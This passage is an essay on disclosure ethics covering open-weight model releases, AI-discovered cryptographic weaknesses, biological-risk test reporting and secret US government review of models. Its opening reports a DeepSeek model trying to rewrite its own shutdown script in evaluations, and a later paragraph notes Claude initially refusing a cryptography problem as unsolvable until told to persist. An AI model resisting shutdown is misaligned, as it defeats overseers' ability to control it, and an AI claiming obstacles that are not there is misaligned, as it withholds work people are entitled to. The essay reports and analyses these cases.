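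DeepSeek will test every model without the safeguards of its online service before publishing the weights. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 percent of tests with those safeguards on and 40 percent with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The tiers have the weakness that Wallace and colleagues warned about, because both standards of comparison move. Once DeepSeek publishes an L2 model, later models are compared with it, and a slightly weaker successor counts as L1. A model in L3 today will fall to L2 when companies with closed models release better ones, though it will be just as dangerous. The red lines are a real safeguard because they don't depend on what competitors have done, but the policy requires a full comparison with them only for the upper two tiers.

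DeepSeek will state in its model cards which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the weights, but it hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis for the most capable models. The public could therefore get the weights of one of these models without the full argument that the release was safe.

### Software freedom

The best-known argument for giving users this kind of control comes from the free software movement. Around 1980 Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, wanted to change a laser printer's software so that it would alert people when it jammed. A researcher at another university had the code but refused to share it because he had promised the manufacturer not to. Stallman came to believe that people should be free to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, and to share copies of the original and their own versions. He argued that without these freedoms,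 the developer controls the program and, through it, the users.

A model released under a permissive licence gives people most of Stallman's software freedoms, though studying it is harder than studying an ordinary program. But those freedoms belong to people who already have the program, so a programmer doesn't have to publish what she writes for herself. Likewise, a developer doesn't wrong any user by training a model and never letting anyone use it.

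A paid service is a harder case because its customers don't receive a program, but their work depends on one they can't study or change. Stallman objects to such services too, and urges people not to use them. If he is right, a company may do wrong by offering a model only as a service. It could correct this by publishing the weights, but also by closing the service, which would leave its customers without the model. So even on this strict view, nobody has a claim to the model's release.

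### The right to share in science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone has the right to share in "scientific advancement and its benefits". A 1966 treaty made a similar right legally binding on the states that have ratified it, which include China but not the United States.

The right to share in the benefits of science, set out in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, is a claim-right, but the duty falls mainly on governments. A government could fulfil it by funding an open model or paying for universities' computing time, without requiring any company to give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Releasing weights is often not the best way to share the benefits. A rural clinic with old laptops would gain more from a cheap AI service than from a model it can't run. The UN committee that interprets the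 covenant calls for precaution where science might cause unacceptable harm, so the right can also be a reason against release.

Scientists have a stronger case for access to model weights than the general public. Kapoor and colleagues note that some research on AI safety requires the weights, and that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat earlier experiments on them. This is a good reason for companies to keep old models available to researchers, but a weaker reason to publish the weights, since a secure archive would serve almost as well.

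### Freedom of expression

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued the US government because its export rules stopped him from freely publishing a program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was protected speech. It later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but another appeals court also ruled in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

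Free speech rights protect model weights less clearly than source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to each other. Nobody can read a file of weights that way. Even if weights are speech, the right belongs to the developer, who would have a liberty to publish, which Hohfeld called a privilege, and a claim that the government not interfere without a strong reason. Nobody else would have a claim to the weights. American courts recognise a right to receive information, but only from someone willing to give it. A developer that refuses to publish could also object to compelled speech, as xAI did.

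### Independence from a few suppliers

Suppose a translation firm builds its business on a closed model. The supplier can triple the price, retire the model or forbid the firm to use it for crime novels. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of closed models decide unilaterally what their models may do, while people who have the weights can decide for themselves. On the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, depending on the supplier's goodwill makes the firm less free, even if the supplier always treats it well.

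American companies appeal to a similar interest. A July 2026 letter to policymakers argued that downloadable models give users more control, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Many signatories presumably also want cheap models, but the interest in control is no less real.

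The firm's interest could give it a claim to some way out of its dependence on its supplier, but OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have to provide it. If Z.AI publishes a model that translates well enough, the firm no longer depends on its supplier, and OpenAI doesn't owe it a second model. Competition law or a long contract might also be enough. The firm has a better claim if the supplier encouraged it to rely on a particular model and then retired that model without notice. The supplier might then owe the firm a copy of the old model, but it wouldn't owe one to anyone else on those grounds.

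These arguments support a liberty to release model weights, which puts the burden of proof on a government that wants to forbid release. None of them gives the public a claim to a developer's best model.

### Openness and the AI race

Consequentialists judge the release of model weights by its effects, so their answer may depend on how far ahead they look. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that greater openness is mostly beneficial in the short term, but that its later effects are much harder to judge. The judgment depends partly on whether we care mainly about people alive now or give equal weight to future generations. If openness speeds up AI, a cure might arrive in time for someone who is 70 today. But if future generations count equally, a few years' delay matters much less than avoiding a permanent disaster.

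Bostrom thought that openness about safety methods and goals was probably good on either view, but that openness about code, science and capabilities could make a race closer. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months making its model safe and still be ahead. If its competitors can download everything it knows, it has no lead, and it could lose the race by spending those six months on safety. Chinese developers' early use of Llama fits this worry. It also shows the benefits of openness, since by August 2026 American companies faced cheaper competition from models that customers could run themselves.

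### Estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open models. The table shows how they applied these steps to two kinds of misuse in early 2024.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | People make images of celebrities or people they know |
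| Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | People already used Photoshop and simpler AI, including a Telegram bot that made over 100,000 images |
| List existing defences | Companies search for flaws themselves and pay others to report them | Platforms can remove the images |
| Look for evidence of added risk | None known | Vast numbers of images, and several incidents of clear harm |
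| Ask how easily new defences could help | Fairly easily, because defenders can use AI too | With difficulty, because the models run on ordinary laptops |
| State the assumptions | Defenders will keep having better tools | People will go on misusing models already released, even if new ones are safe |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (Kapoor et al., 2024) concluded that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but considerable risk in the creation of non-consensual intimate imagery. It also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly covered some steps of its risk assessment framework. Much of the disagreement about open models arose because researchers had made different assumptions and compared the models with different baselines.

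The first column is now out of date. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep getting better tools and that AI would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. A model like Astra puts both in doubt. Anyone deciding whether to publish the weights of a model with similar skills would have to repeat the steps, and might well get a different answer.

The six steps don't settle whether to release a model, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate the risks of release but leave out the benefits, which the consequentialist test also counts. They also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, which matter more because release is permanent.

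### Evidence on misuse and benefits since 2024

Later evidence supports the second column. In the first half of 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks images of child sexual abuse, confirmed 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos, up from two in the same period of 2024. Its analysts found that the makers of the most realistic videos had started from freely available models.

People also misuse closed models, but the developer has a chance to notice. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations. The company banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had used a downloaded model, the model's developer could not have done either. This difference also biases the evidence on misuse, because misuse of open models can go unrecorded while companies publish reports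 on misuse of their own services.

The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated in 2025 that customers could save around $25 billion a year by switching to open models wherever these were cheaper and just as good. But most customers hadn't switched, so most of these savings were hypothetical. Open models also help security teams, who can run them on their own systems when they don't want to send details of an attack to another company.

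Developers may be able to reduce the risk without giving up these benefits. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which leaving dangerous material out of the training data made models much harder to misuse later, without weakening their other abilities. OpenAI tried a milder version, roughly halving the amount of some biology data it used for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as a similar one trained on the full amount. Even thorough filtering doesn't stop someone from supplying the missing information when they use the model.

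### The unilateralist's curse

Developers may release model weights too often even if each of them considers the risks carefully. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and who can each take some action alone. If each acts on their own judgment, someone will take the action more often than is best, because the most optimistic person can take it even if everyone else decides against it.

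Suppose ten developers have similar models that would be dangerous to release. Each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one releases is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40 percent. To bring it back down to 5 percent, each developer would have to reduce its own chance of a mistake to about 0.5 percent.

This result depends heavily on the developers' errors being independent. If all ten read the same evidence in the same way, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would be only 5 percent. Real developers are somewhere in between. Suppose they use the same safety test, which has a 4 percent chance of missing the danger and misleading all of them. If their other errors are independent and each developer still has a 5 percent chance of error overall, the chance of a release is about 14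 percent.

Shared mistakes make a release less likely, but they also make the developers' agreement weaker evidence that the model is safe. If the ten developers voted and their mistakes were independent, the chance that six or more would wrongly call the model safe would be about three in a million. If they all relied on the flawed test, the chance would be at least 4 percent. Voting therefore protects well against one developer's own mistake but hardly at all against a flawed test that everyone uses.

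Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy, under which people in this position give weight to what the rest of the group would do. Leahy did something like this in 2019 when he kept his version of GPT-2 private, but his restraint made no difference because Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs two months later.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner is often whoever most overestimated the item's value. A bidder who knows this can bid less. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise objects to the idea that the curse affects any group, however its members reason. A developer that learns it is the only one of ten in favour of release can take this as evidence that it has missed something. But it can do so only if it knows what the others think,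 and competitors often keep their safety tests secret.

Giving every developer a veto would cause the opposite problem. If the model is safe, and each of the ten has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will block its release. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. That's a fair point about actions in general, since people have often done good by defying a consensus. It's less persuasive for weights, because a developer can't take back weights it has published, whereas a group that decides against release can reconsider later.

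### A small chance of catastrophe and many modest claims

A hypothetical release of a powerful model might give two million people and organisations more control over the AI they use, worth $200 to each of them, or $400 million in total. It might also carry a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use the model to start a pandemic that kills a million people, which is an expected loss of 100 lives. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion, and the release fails on consequentialist grounds. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be $100 million and the release would pass. Developers have no test that could establish which of the two probabilities is right.

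The arguments from rights don't give the two million users a claim-right to the weights. If they did, the developer would have to release the model unless the $600 million shortfall exceeded the threshold *T*. If the developer has a liberty to publish, the government may forbid a release only if the harm exceeds the benefit by more than *T*. The developer could therefore be wrong to release this model even though the government had no right to stop it.

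Comparing complaints one person at a time doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on when we make the comparison. Before the release, each of the world's eight billion people faces a 1 in 80 million chance of dying because of it. At the same $10 million per life, each person's complaint is worth about 13 cents, so a user who would lose $200 worth of control if the weights were withheld has a much stronger one. The philosopher Johann Frick defends comparing people's prospects in advance, and on that approach the developer may release a model that fails the consequentialist test. If we instead suppose the pandemic has happened, and compare the complaint of someone it killed with that of someone who would have had to keep paying for a service, the developer must not release the model, however many users would benefit.

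People who would never use the model can also object that nobody asked for their consent. A user can accept a risk for the sake of her own independence, but she can't accept it for a farmer in Bolivia who has never heard of the developer. A ban on imposing any risk on others would be too strict, since it would rule out driving. But drivers carry insurance and the police can take away their licences, whereas nobody can take back the weights once they are released.

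The two grounds also differ over a common justification for release, that someone else would publish a similar model within months anyway. If that is true, it is a good consequentialist argument, because the release adds little risk. It is much weaker if the victims have a right not to be put in danger, just as a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has just threatened his wife isn't excused because the man could have bought one next door.

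Many of users' claims don't require a developer's newest model. The translation firm in Lisbon could manage well with a model two years behind the frontier, and companies and governments would have had those two years to prepare for its dangers. A university laboratory that studies whether the newest models deceive their testers can't wait that long, but it doesn't need its own copy of the weights to examine them.

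## Weaknesses in encryption found by AI in 2026

Nobody can withdraw a published method for breaking encryption or recall released model weights. But people who rely on encryption can protect themselves by replacing it if they know it has a weakness. This gives them a stronger claim to that information than most people have to model weights, although the same information could help anyone trying to read their messages.

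### From HAWK to a government warning

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results published in July. The first concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by NIST, the US standards institute, for signatures that would withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a weakness that halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys, using about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

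The second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model improved the best known attack on a deliberately weakened version, which scrambles the data 7 times instead of 10, but this does not affect the full cipher.

Anthropic could publish both results in full because nobody was relying on HAWK or on the weakened AES. It told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government and some companies advance copies of the papers, and released them in July with code that demonstrates the HAWK result. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness in a system that people depend on.

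The company was more cautious in November. On November 16 it sent several cryptographers a set of results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new post-quantum standards (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). It published the results two weeks later. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using the new attack against those standards would require a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The group, several of whose members had seen the results early, advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards.

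The public knows least about the most important findings. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices jointly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the cryptography. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the two companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are also unrelated to the lattice results. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

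### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or from an idea alone. Bostrom points out that showing a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one, because they know the effort can succeed.

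So even a bare warning can help attackers. Anthropic's work on AES is a small example. Claude at first wouldn't attempt the problem, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and it made progress only after a researcher told it to keep looking for something new. People who run similar models elsewhere now know that two companies have found weaknesses in encryption in use, so they may be more willing to spend another $100,000 when the first attempt fails.

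A result that is an information hazard may also protect people, so the label alone doesn't settle whether to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether each side would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, whether there is a fix, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

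For an ordinary software flaw, these considerations usually favour publishing after a delay. The finder tells the company responsible, which releases a fix, often within 90 days. Publication then warns people who haven't installed the fix and helps other programmers avoid the mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting this custom, because many harmful uses of AI have no such fix.

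### Why encryption takes years to replace

Most security flaws are mistakes in a particular program. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses that method, even those written without mistakes. Fixing it requires switching to a different method, which both sides of a connection have to support. A bank can add the new method to its website in a week, but it may have to keep the old one for customers whose phones don't support the new one.

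*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) gives another reason for the delay. Computers decide which websites and software updates to trust by checking certificates, which depend on a few master certificates called roots. If an attacker can forge certificates under an old root, every device that still trusts that root is exposed, even if it also trusts a safer one. Devices therefore have to stop trusting the old root as well as add the new one. Some devices can't change the method they use to check updates, so their owners have to replace the hardware.

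Governments have been slow at easier tasks. Hurst recalls that the United States told its agencies to sign their internet domain names, a protection against forged addresses, by December 2009. Almost seventeen years later, NIST still finds unsigned federal domains. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations with valuable data or critical systems to finish their most important work on post-quantum encryption by January 2031.

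Replacing a weak encryption method does not protect messages that someone has already recorded. A spy can store encrypted traffic now and read it once he has a way to break the encryption. If a hospital sends a patient's records in 2026 and changes its encryption in 2028, anyone who copied the 2026 traffic still has the records under the older, weaker encryption. An early warning is therefore more valuable than it would be for a software flaw, and publishing the method of attack can do harm long after the last old system has gone.

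Researchers could eventually publish a method that works only against signatures, because forging an old type of signature is mostly useless once no device accepts it. If a method can reveal encrypted secrets, they have to wait until those secrets no longer matter.

### What each level of detail gives away

Whoever finds a weakness in encryption can reveal that it exists, which systems it affects, or how it works. The table shows what each level of disclosure offers the people who might ask for it and an attacker.

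| Information | Who could claim it | What they could do with it | What an attacker would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | Anyone who relies on encryption | Install updates promptly, move to the new standards sooner, avoid sending long-lived secrets | Knowledge that a search can succeed |
| Which systems it affects | Organisations that run those systems, and people whose secrets pass through them | Replace those systems first | Knowledge of where to search and whose traffic to record |
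| How it works | Cryptographers and standards bodies have the best case, mainly because of the good they could do with it | Check the finding, measure the danger and look for similar weaknesses | The ability to attack, given enough computing |

The US government meant to stay at the first level, but it also had to tell people what to do. The NSA's technical guidance lists methods that operators should look for in their systems and allows some others as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used encryption library, compared the two groups in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

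Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed this. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA was already recommending the same stopgaps in 2025 and would probably have listed them again even without a new discovery. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) adds that the agency typically recommends only one method of each kind, so a method it leaves out isn't necessarily unsafe.

Valsorda may be wrong, but any attacker skilled enough to use a mathematical weakness can read the guidance as closely as he did, while the manager of a clinic's computers probably can't. If Valsorda is right, the government's vagueness withheld the second level of detail from the clinic but not from the attackers it was meant to stop.

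### How the best level changes with replacement time

Suppose a company has found a weakness and wants to maximise the expected benefit of disclosing it, compared with saying nothing. Each level of detail has a fixed benefit *B*, because it helps defenders choose what to replace and find related problems. It also adds a risk of *r* dollars for every month until people have replaced the affected systems. If that takes *t* months, the net value is

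*B* − *r* × *t*

In this example, which uses invented figures, a bare warning has a benefit of $100 million and adds $1 million of expected harm a month. Naming the systems has a benefit of $300 million and adds $10 million of expected harm a month, and publishing the method has a benefit of $400 million and adds $60 million a month. Each level of disclosure includes the ones before it.

| Time needed to replace the systems | Warning only | Naming the systems | Publishing the method |
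|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $99 million | $290 million | **$340 million** |
| 12 months | $88 million | **$180 million** | −$320 million |
| 60 months | **$40 million** | −$300 million | −$3.2 billion |

Publishing the method is best if replacement takes less than two months, which is roughly how long it takes for an ordinary software flaw. If it takes between two and about 22 months, the company should name the systems but withhold the method. If it takes longer, up to 100 months, the company should only warn people, and beyond that it should say nothing.

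The last two results depend on the assumption that nobody else finds the weakness. If attackers would discover it themselves within a year, disclosure adds risk for only the first 12 months, however long replacement takes, and the last row of the table becomes the same as the middle one. Naming the systems is then worth $180 million and a bare warning only $88 million. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They used this to argue for replacing old encryption quickly, but it's also a reason to tell people which systems to replace.

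The benefit of naming systems probably grows with *t* as well. An organisation with five years of work ahead has more to gain from starting in the right place than one that can do everything in a month. If attackers have stored years of traffic, the harm from publishing the method also continues after the last system is replaced. Both corrections make the middle level look better than it does in the table. They also mean that a company should reconsider its choice of level as replacement goes on, but the joint statement sets no date for doing so.

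### The claim to be warned and the claim not to be endangered

The rights-based ground starts from what the companies owe people who rely on encryption, which is most obviously a warning. Those people include almost everyone, so the victims are no easier to identify than in the *Thompson* case, where the court found no duty to warn a whole neighbourhood. But a general warning does more good here, because a hospital or bank that acts on it protects all its patients or customers, including those who never heard about it.

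The strength of a person's claim to be warned about a weakness depends on what the encryption protects. In the SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, but he doesn't much mind if someone can read his Amazon purchases by then. A dissident sending a lawyer the names of witnesses has far more reason to want a warning than an online shopper does, and she needs it before she sends them.

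The companies could reply that they didn't create the weaknesses. Someone who notices a crack in a bridge ought to report it, but it's less clear that every driver has a right to be told by her. The companies are more involved than she is, since they build models that can find such weaknesses and sell access to models that may soon be able to. If their products make encryption easier to break, people who depend on it can reasonably claim a warning. The companies say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop such attacks. The better those safeguards work, the more the claim to a warning has to rest on an ordinary duty to help others when one can do so with little sacrifice.

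People also have a right not to be endangered by the companies, and publishing the method would endanger them. Most defenders of rights think the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. Consequentialists give no special weight to this difference. If silence would lead to 1,000 stolen medical records and publication to 900, they would favor publication, even though the company would have given the thieves the method. Those who think the duty not to harm is stricter would say that the 900 patients can object to the company's helping the thieves, and that protecting other patients doesn't answer their objection.

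For most people the two claims are compatible, because the company can warn them that a weakness exists without publishing the method. Scanlon, who defines rights so that they don't conflict, would presumably say that the claim to a warning never included a claim to the method.

Naming the affected encryption method could help some people but put others at risk. For example, a clinic in Leeds might be able to change the encryption on its patient website over a weekend if it knew the website was affected. A water supplier in the same city might need four years to change the same method on its 40,000 meters because an engineer has to visit each one. The clinic's patients would want the company to name the method, but the water supplier's customers would much rather it didn't, and the patients can't accept the risk on their behalf.

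Telling the operators privately would help if there were few of them. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, saying the company had been briefed but couldn't give all the details yet. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, so briefing it probably protects more people than briefing any single clinic. But a patient whose clinic uses a smaller supplier has the same claim to protection as one whose clinic uses Cloudflare, and briefing every clinic and water company would be almost the same as publishing.

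The NSA, which was told first, could also exploit the weakness, since it intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. A journalist in Brazil who relies on the same encryption could object that two companies told a foreign intelligence agency how to read her messages before they told her there was a problem. A consequentialist might still defend reporting to the government because it can coordinate replacing the encryption better than the companies can. The journalist's objection is harder to answer if it rests on a right not to be endangered by anyone.

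### Whether a warning needs proof

Replacing a hospital's encryption may cost millions, and a hurried replacement can take important systems out of service. A manager who has to justify the expense can fairly ask for evidence that the weakness is real. People respond to a fire alarm without proof of a fire because leaving the building takes ten minutes.

Both the NSA and the AI companies give people reasons to be suspicious. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes the NSA as an agency that much of the cryptography community regards as malicious. The AI companies gain publicity from stories about how powerful their models are, as OpenAI's critics complained when it withheld GPT-2.

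But she also has evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, which would be expensive to do for publicity. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid" after the NSA had briefed his agency. Anthropic also has a track record, because anyone with the skill can run its HAWK code and see that it works. This evidence falls well short of proof, but it seems enough to justify starting sooner on a replacement she would have to make anyway.

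Researchers who withhold details can still offer evidence through a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without telling them anything else. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) used one to support an estimate of what a future quantum computer would need to attack cryptocurrencies. The paper argues that the difficulty of fixing these weaknesses justifies withholding the details, but that estimates without supporting data can look unscientific. Its proof shows that the researchers have a working design of a stated size for one component, without revealing the design. Readers still have to follow the reasoning from that component to the estimate for the whole attack.

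Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps do something similar, but they would have to state what they were proving, which would ordinarily reveal which system is weak. In principle, they could prove that at least one of ten named systems is weak without showing which, but this would narrow an attacker's search to those ten. It is hard to prove a claim while keeping it vague, so a developer that wants to stay at the first level has to rely largely on trust.

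A warning without proof can therefore meet people's claim to be warned if they have good reason to believe it and can tell what to do. The December warnings met the first condition better than the second. Garrett notes that people took the NSA to mean that all cryptography was broken, that everything was fine, or that it depended. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, a day after Prince had advised organisations to assume that both of the main older methods were at risk. The advice to move to post-quantum encryption was clear, but an organisation with limited staff also had to know how fast to move and where to begin, and two sensible people could reach opposite conclusions about this from the warnings.

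### Knodel, Goldwasser and the case for saying more

In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Her main example is the lattice results. On November 26, the journal *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A new website then appeared for the Cryptography Incident Review Group, listing respected cryptographers and promising a statement, and many people took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe. The group later published an analysis that found no practical danger. People who had waited for it would have avoided several days of alarm without missing anything.

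This argument is persuasive about November, when the cryptographers had the results in hand and the public could reasonably be asked to wait two weeks for an answer that was coming. It is less persuasive about the weaknesses in deployed systems, because nobody has promised a date for the details and no independent group has published an assessment of them. A hospital asked to wait five years would have to make its decisions without an answer.

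Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, welcomes careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten deployed systems, especially where people need time to respond (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people's confidence in the field.

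Her distinction makes sense on consequentialist grounds. Withholding a method keeps it from attackers who haven't found it, whereas stopping the research keeps defenders ignorant and leaves foreign attackers free to continue. But the two are hard to keep separate for long. As Goldwasser says, cryptography owes much of its strength to open inquiry and review by other experts. If every serious discovery goes to a government and stays there, the companies can continue their research at full speed while everyone else falls behind.

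Soghoian makes the fullest case for saying more. NIST sets the civilian standards, but it named no affected method in its December 3 statement and apparently didn't address the private discoveries. As he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so the public has had to rely on guesses and rumours. He fears a rush like the one to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. He also thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should have a say in decisions to keep weaknesses secret, since the NSA might already have known about these and kept quiet to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information can say whether it did.

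His argument about panic supports naming the affected systems more than publishing the method. Suppose a hospital has 200 systems, and 30 of them use the weak encryption. If it knows which 30, it can replace them this year and test each one properly. Otherwise it may try to replace all 200 at once and break a few that did not need urgent attention. It would eventually have to replace many of the other 170 because of quantum computers, but at its own pace.

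The Cryptography Incident Review Group urges another kind of disclosure, in which AI companies report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. This would help people choose a replacement, but it could also reveal which systems are weak. If a company lists the 20 common systems it tested and the 19 that survived, readers can work out which one didn't. The companies have already disclosed a little of this by stating that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. That tells people what they can safely switch to and still leaves attackers with many possible targets.

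### Reports on biological weapons tests

Developers face a similar choice when they test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people with no special training drafted plans for acquiring such weapons. Those who could use the model scored 63 percent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 percent. Anthropic published the scores but not the plans or what the better ones got right. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) covers practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 percent right, about twice the average for expert virologists answering questions in their own fields. The researchers did not make the full set of questions public. Today's models are considerably stronger than Claude Opus 4 or o3.

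A bare warning, the first level of detail, is less useful for biological weapons than for encryption. A hospital that learns its encryption is weak can replace it, but it can't replace its patients' immune systems. The public can still press for stricter rules, so its claim to this information rests mainly on people's interest in political decisions about their safety. A bare warning can also do more harm. Bostrom quotes an al-Qaeda leader who wrote that the group noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

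At the second level, a report would identify which steps a model helps with. The people who most need this information are officials, vaccine researchers and the companies that make DNA to order, which can check for suspicious purchases. There are few enough of them to tell in confidence, so partial disclosure works better here than for encryption, where the clinic, the water company and millions of others all have encryption to replace.

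The test questions and the model's best answers would help almost nobody outside those groups protect themselves. In the calculation above, *t* has no end, so it is never time to publish this material. A trick for getting past a model's safeguards is an exception, because a company can often fix its own service within days and then describe the trick, much as it would an ordinary software flaw. If people have downloaded the weights, though, the trick may still work on their copies.

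Withholding all this leaves readers unable to judge the results. They can't tell whether a plan that scored 63 percent would have worked, or whether a model failed a test because it knew too little or because the company hadn't tried hard to get the answers out of it. The second doubt is more serious because a company that reports a harmless result can go ahead and sell its product, while one that reports a dangerous result may enjoy the attention but has to add safeguards and perhaps delay the product. Reassuring results therefore need outside checking more than warnings do, and so does the official view that the weaknesses in encryption pose no immediate threat. If a developer reports that its model failed a biology test, it should let independent biologists read the questions and try the model, even if nobody else sees the questions.

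## Secret government review of unreleased models

When a developer withholds the questions from a biology test, readers know that it ran the test and that the questions are missing, so they can argue about whether it should have published them. A government can also hide that it is withholding anything. In 2026 the US government reviewed AI models before their release under rules it didn't publish, and the NSA asked leading developers to pause some of their research without telling the public. Many people who would accept the review and the pause might still object to not having known about them.

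### What the public knows about the review

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, began the review. It directed the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access.

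Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it authorises no licensing or preclearance requirement. But Breaking Defense (2026) concluded that companies can't opt out of NSA oversight, because the agency runs the classified test regardless. That may overstate the agency's power, since the order gives it no obvious way to test an unreleased model that a developer withholds.

Officials finished the detailed framework by August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. The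 NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

VandeHei (2026) made a more serious claim in Axios on December 6. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime. Only Axios has reported this, and VandeHei names neither the models nor his sources for this claim. "Pulled back" could mean anything from a blocked release to a two-week delay that the developer readily accepted. An outright rejection would be hard to reconcile with the June order, unless the developer was free to ignore the rejection.

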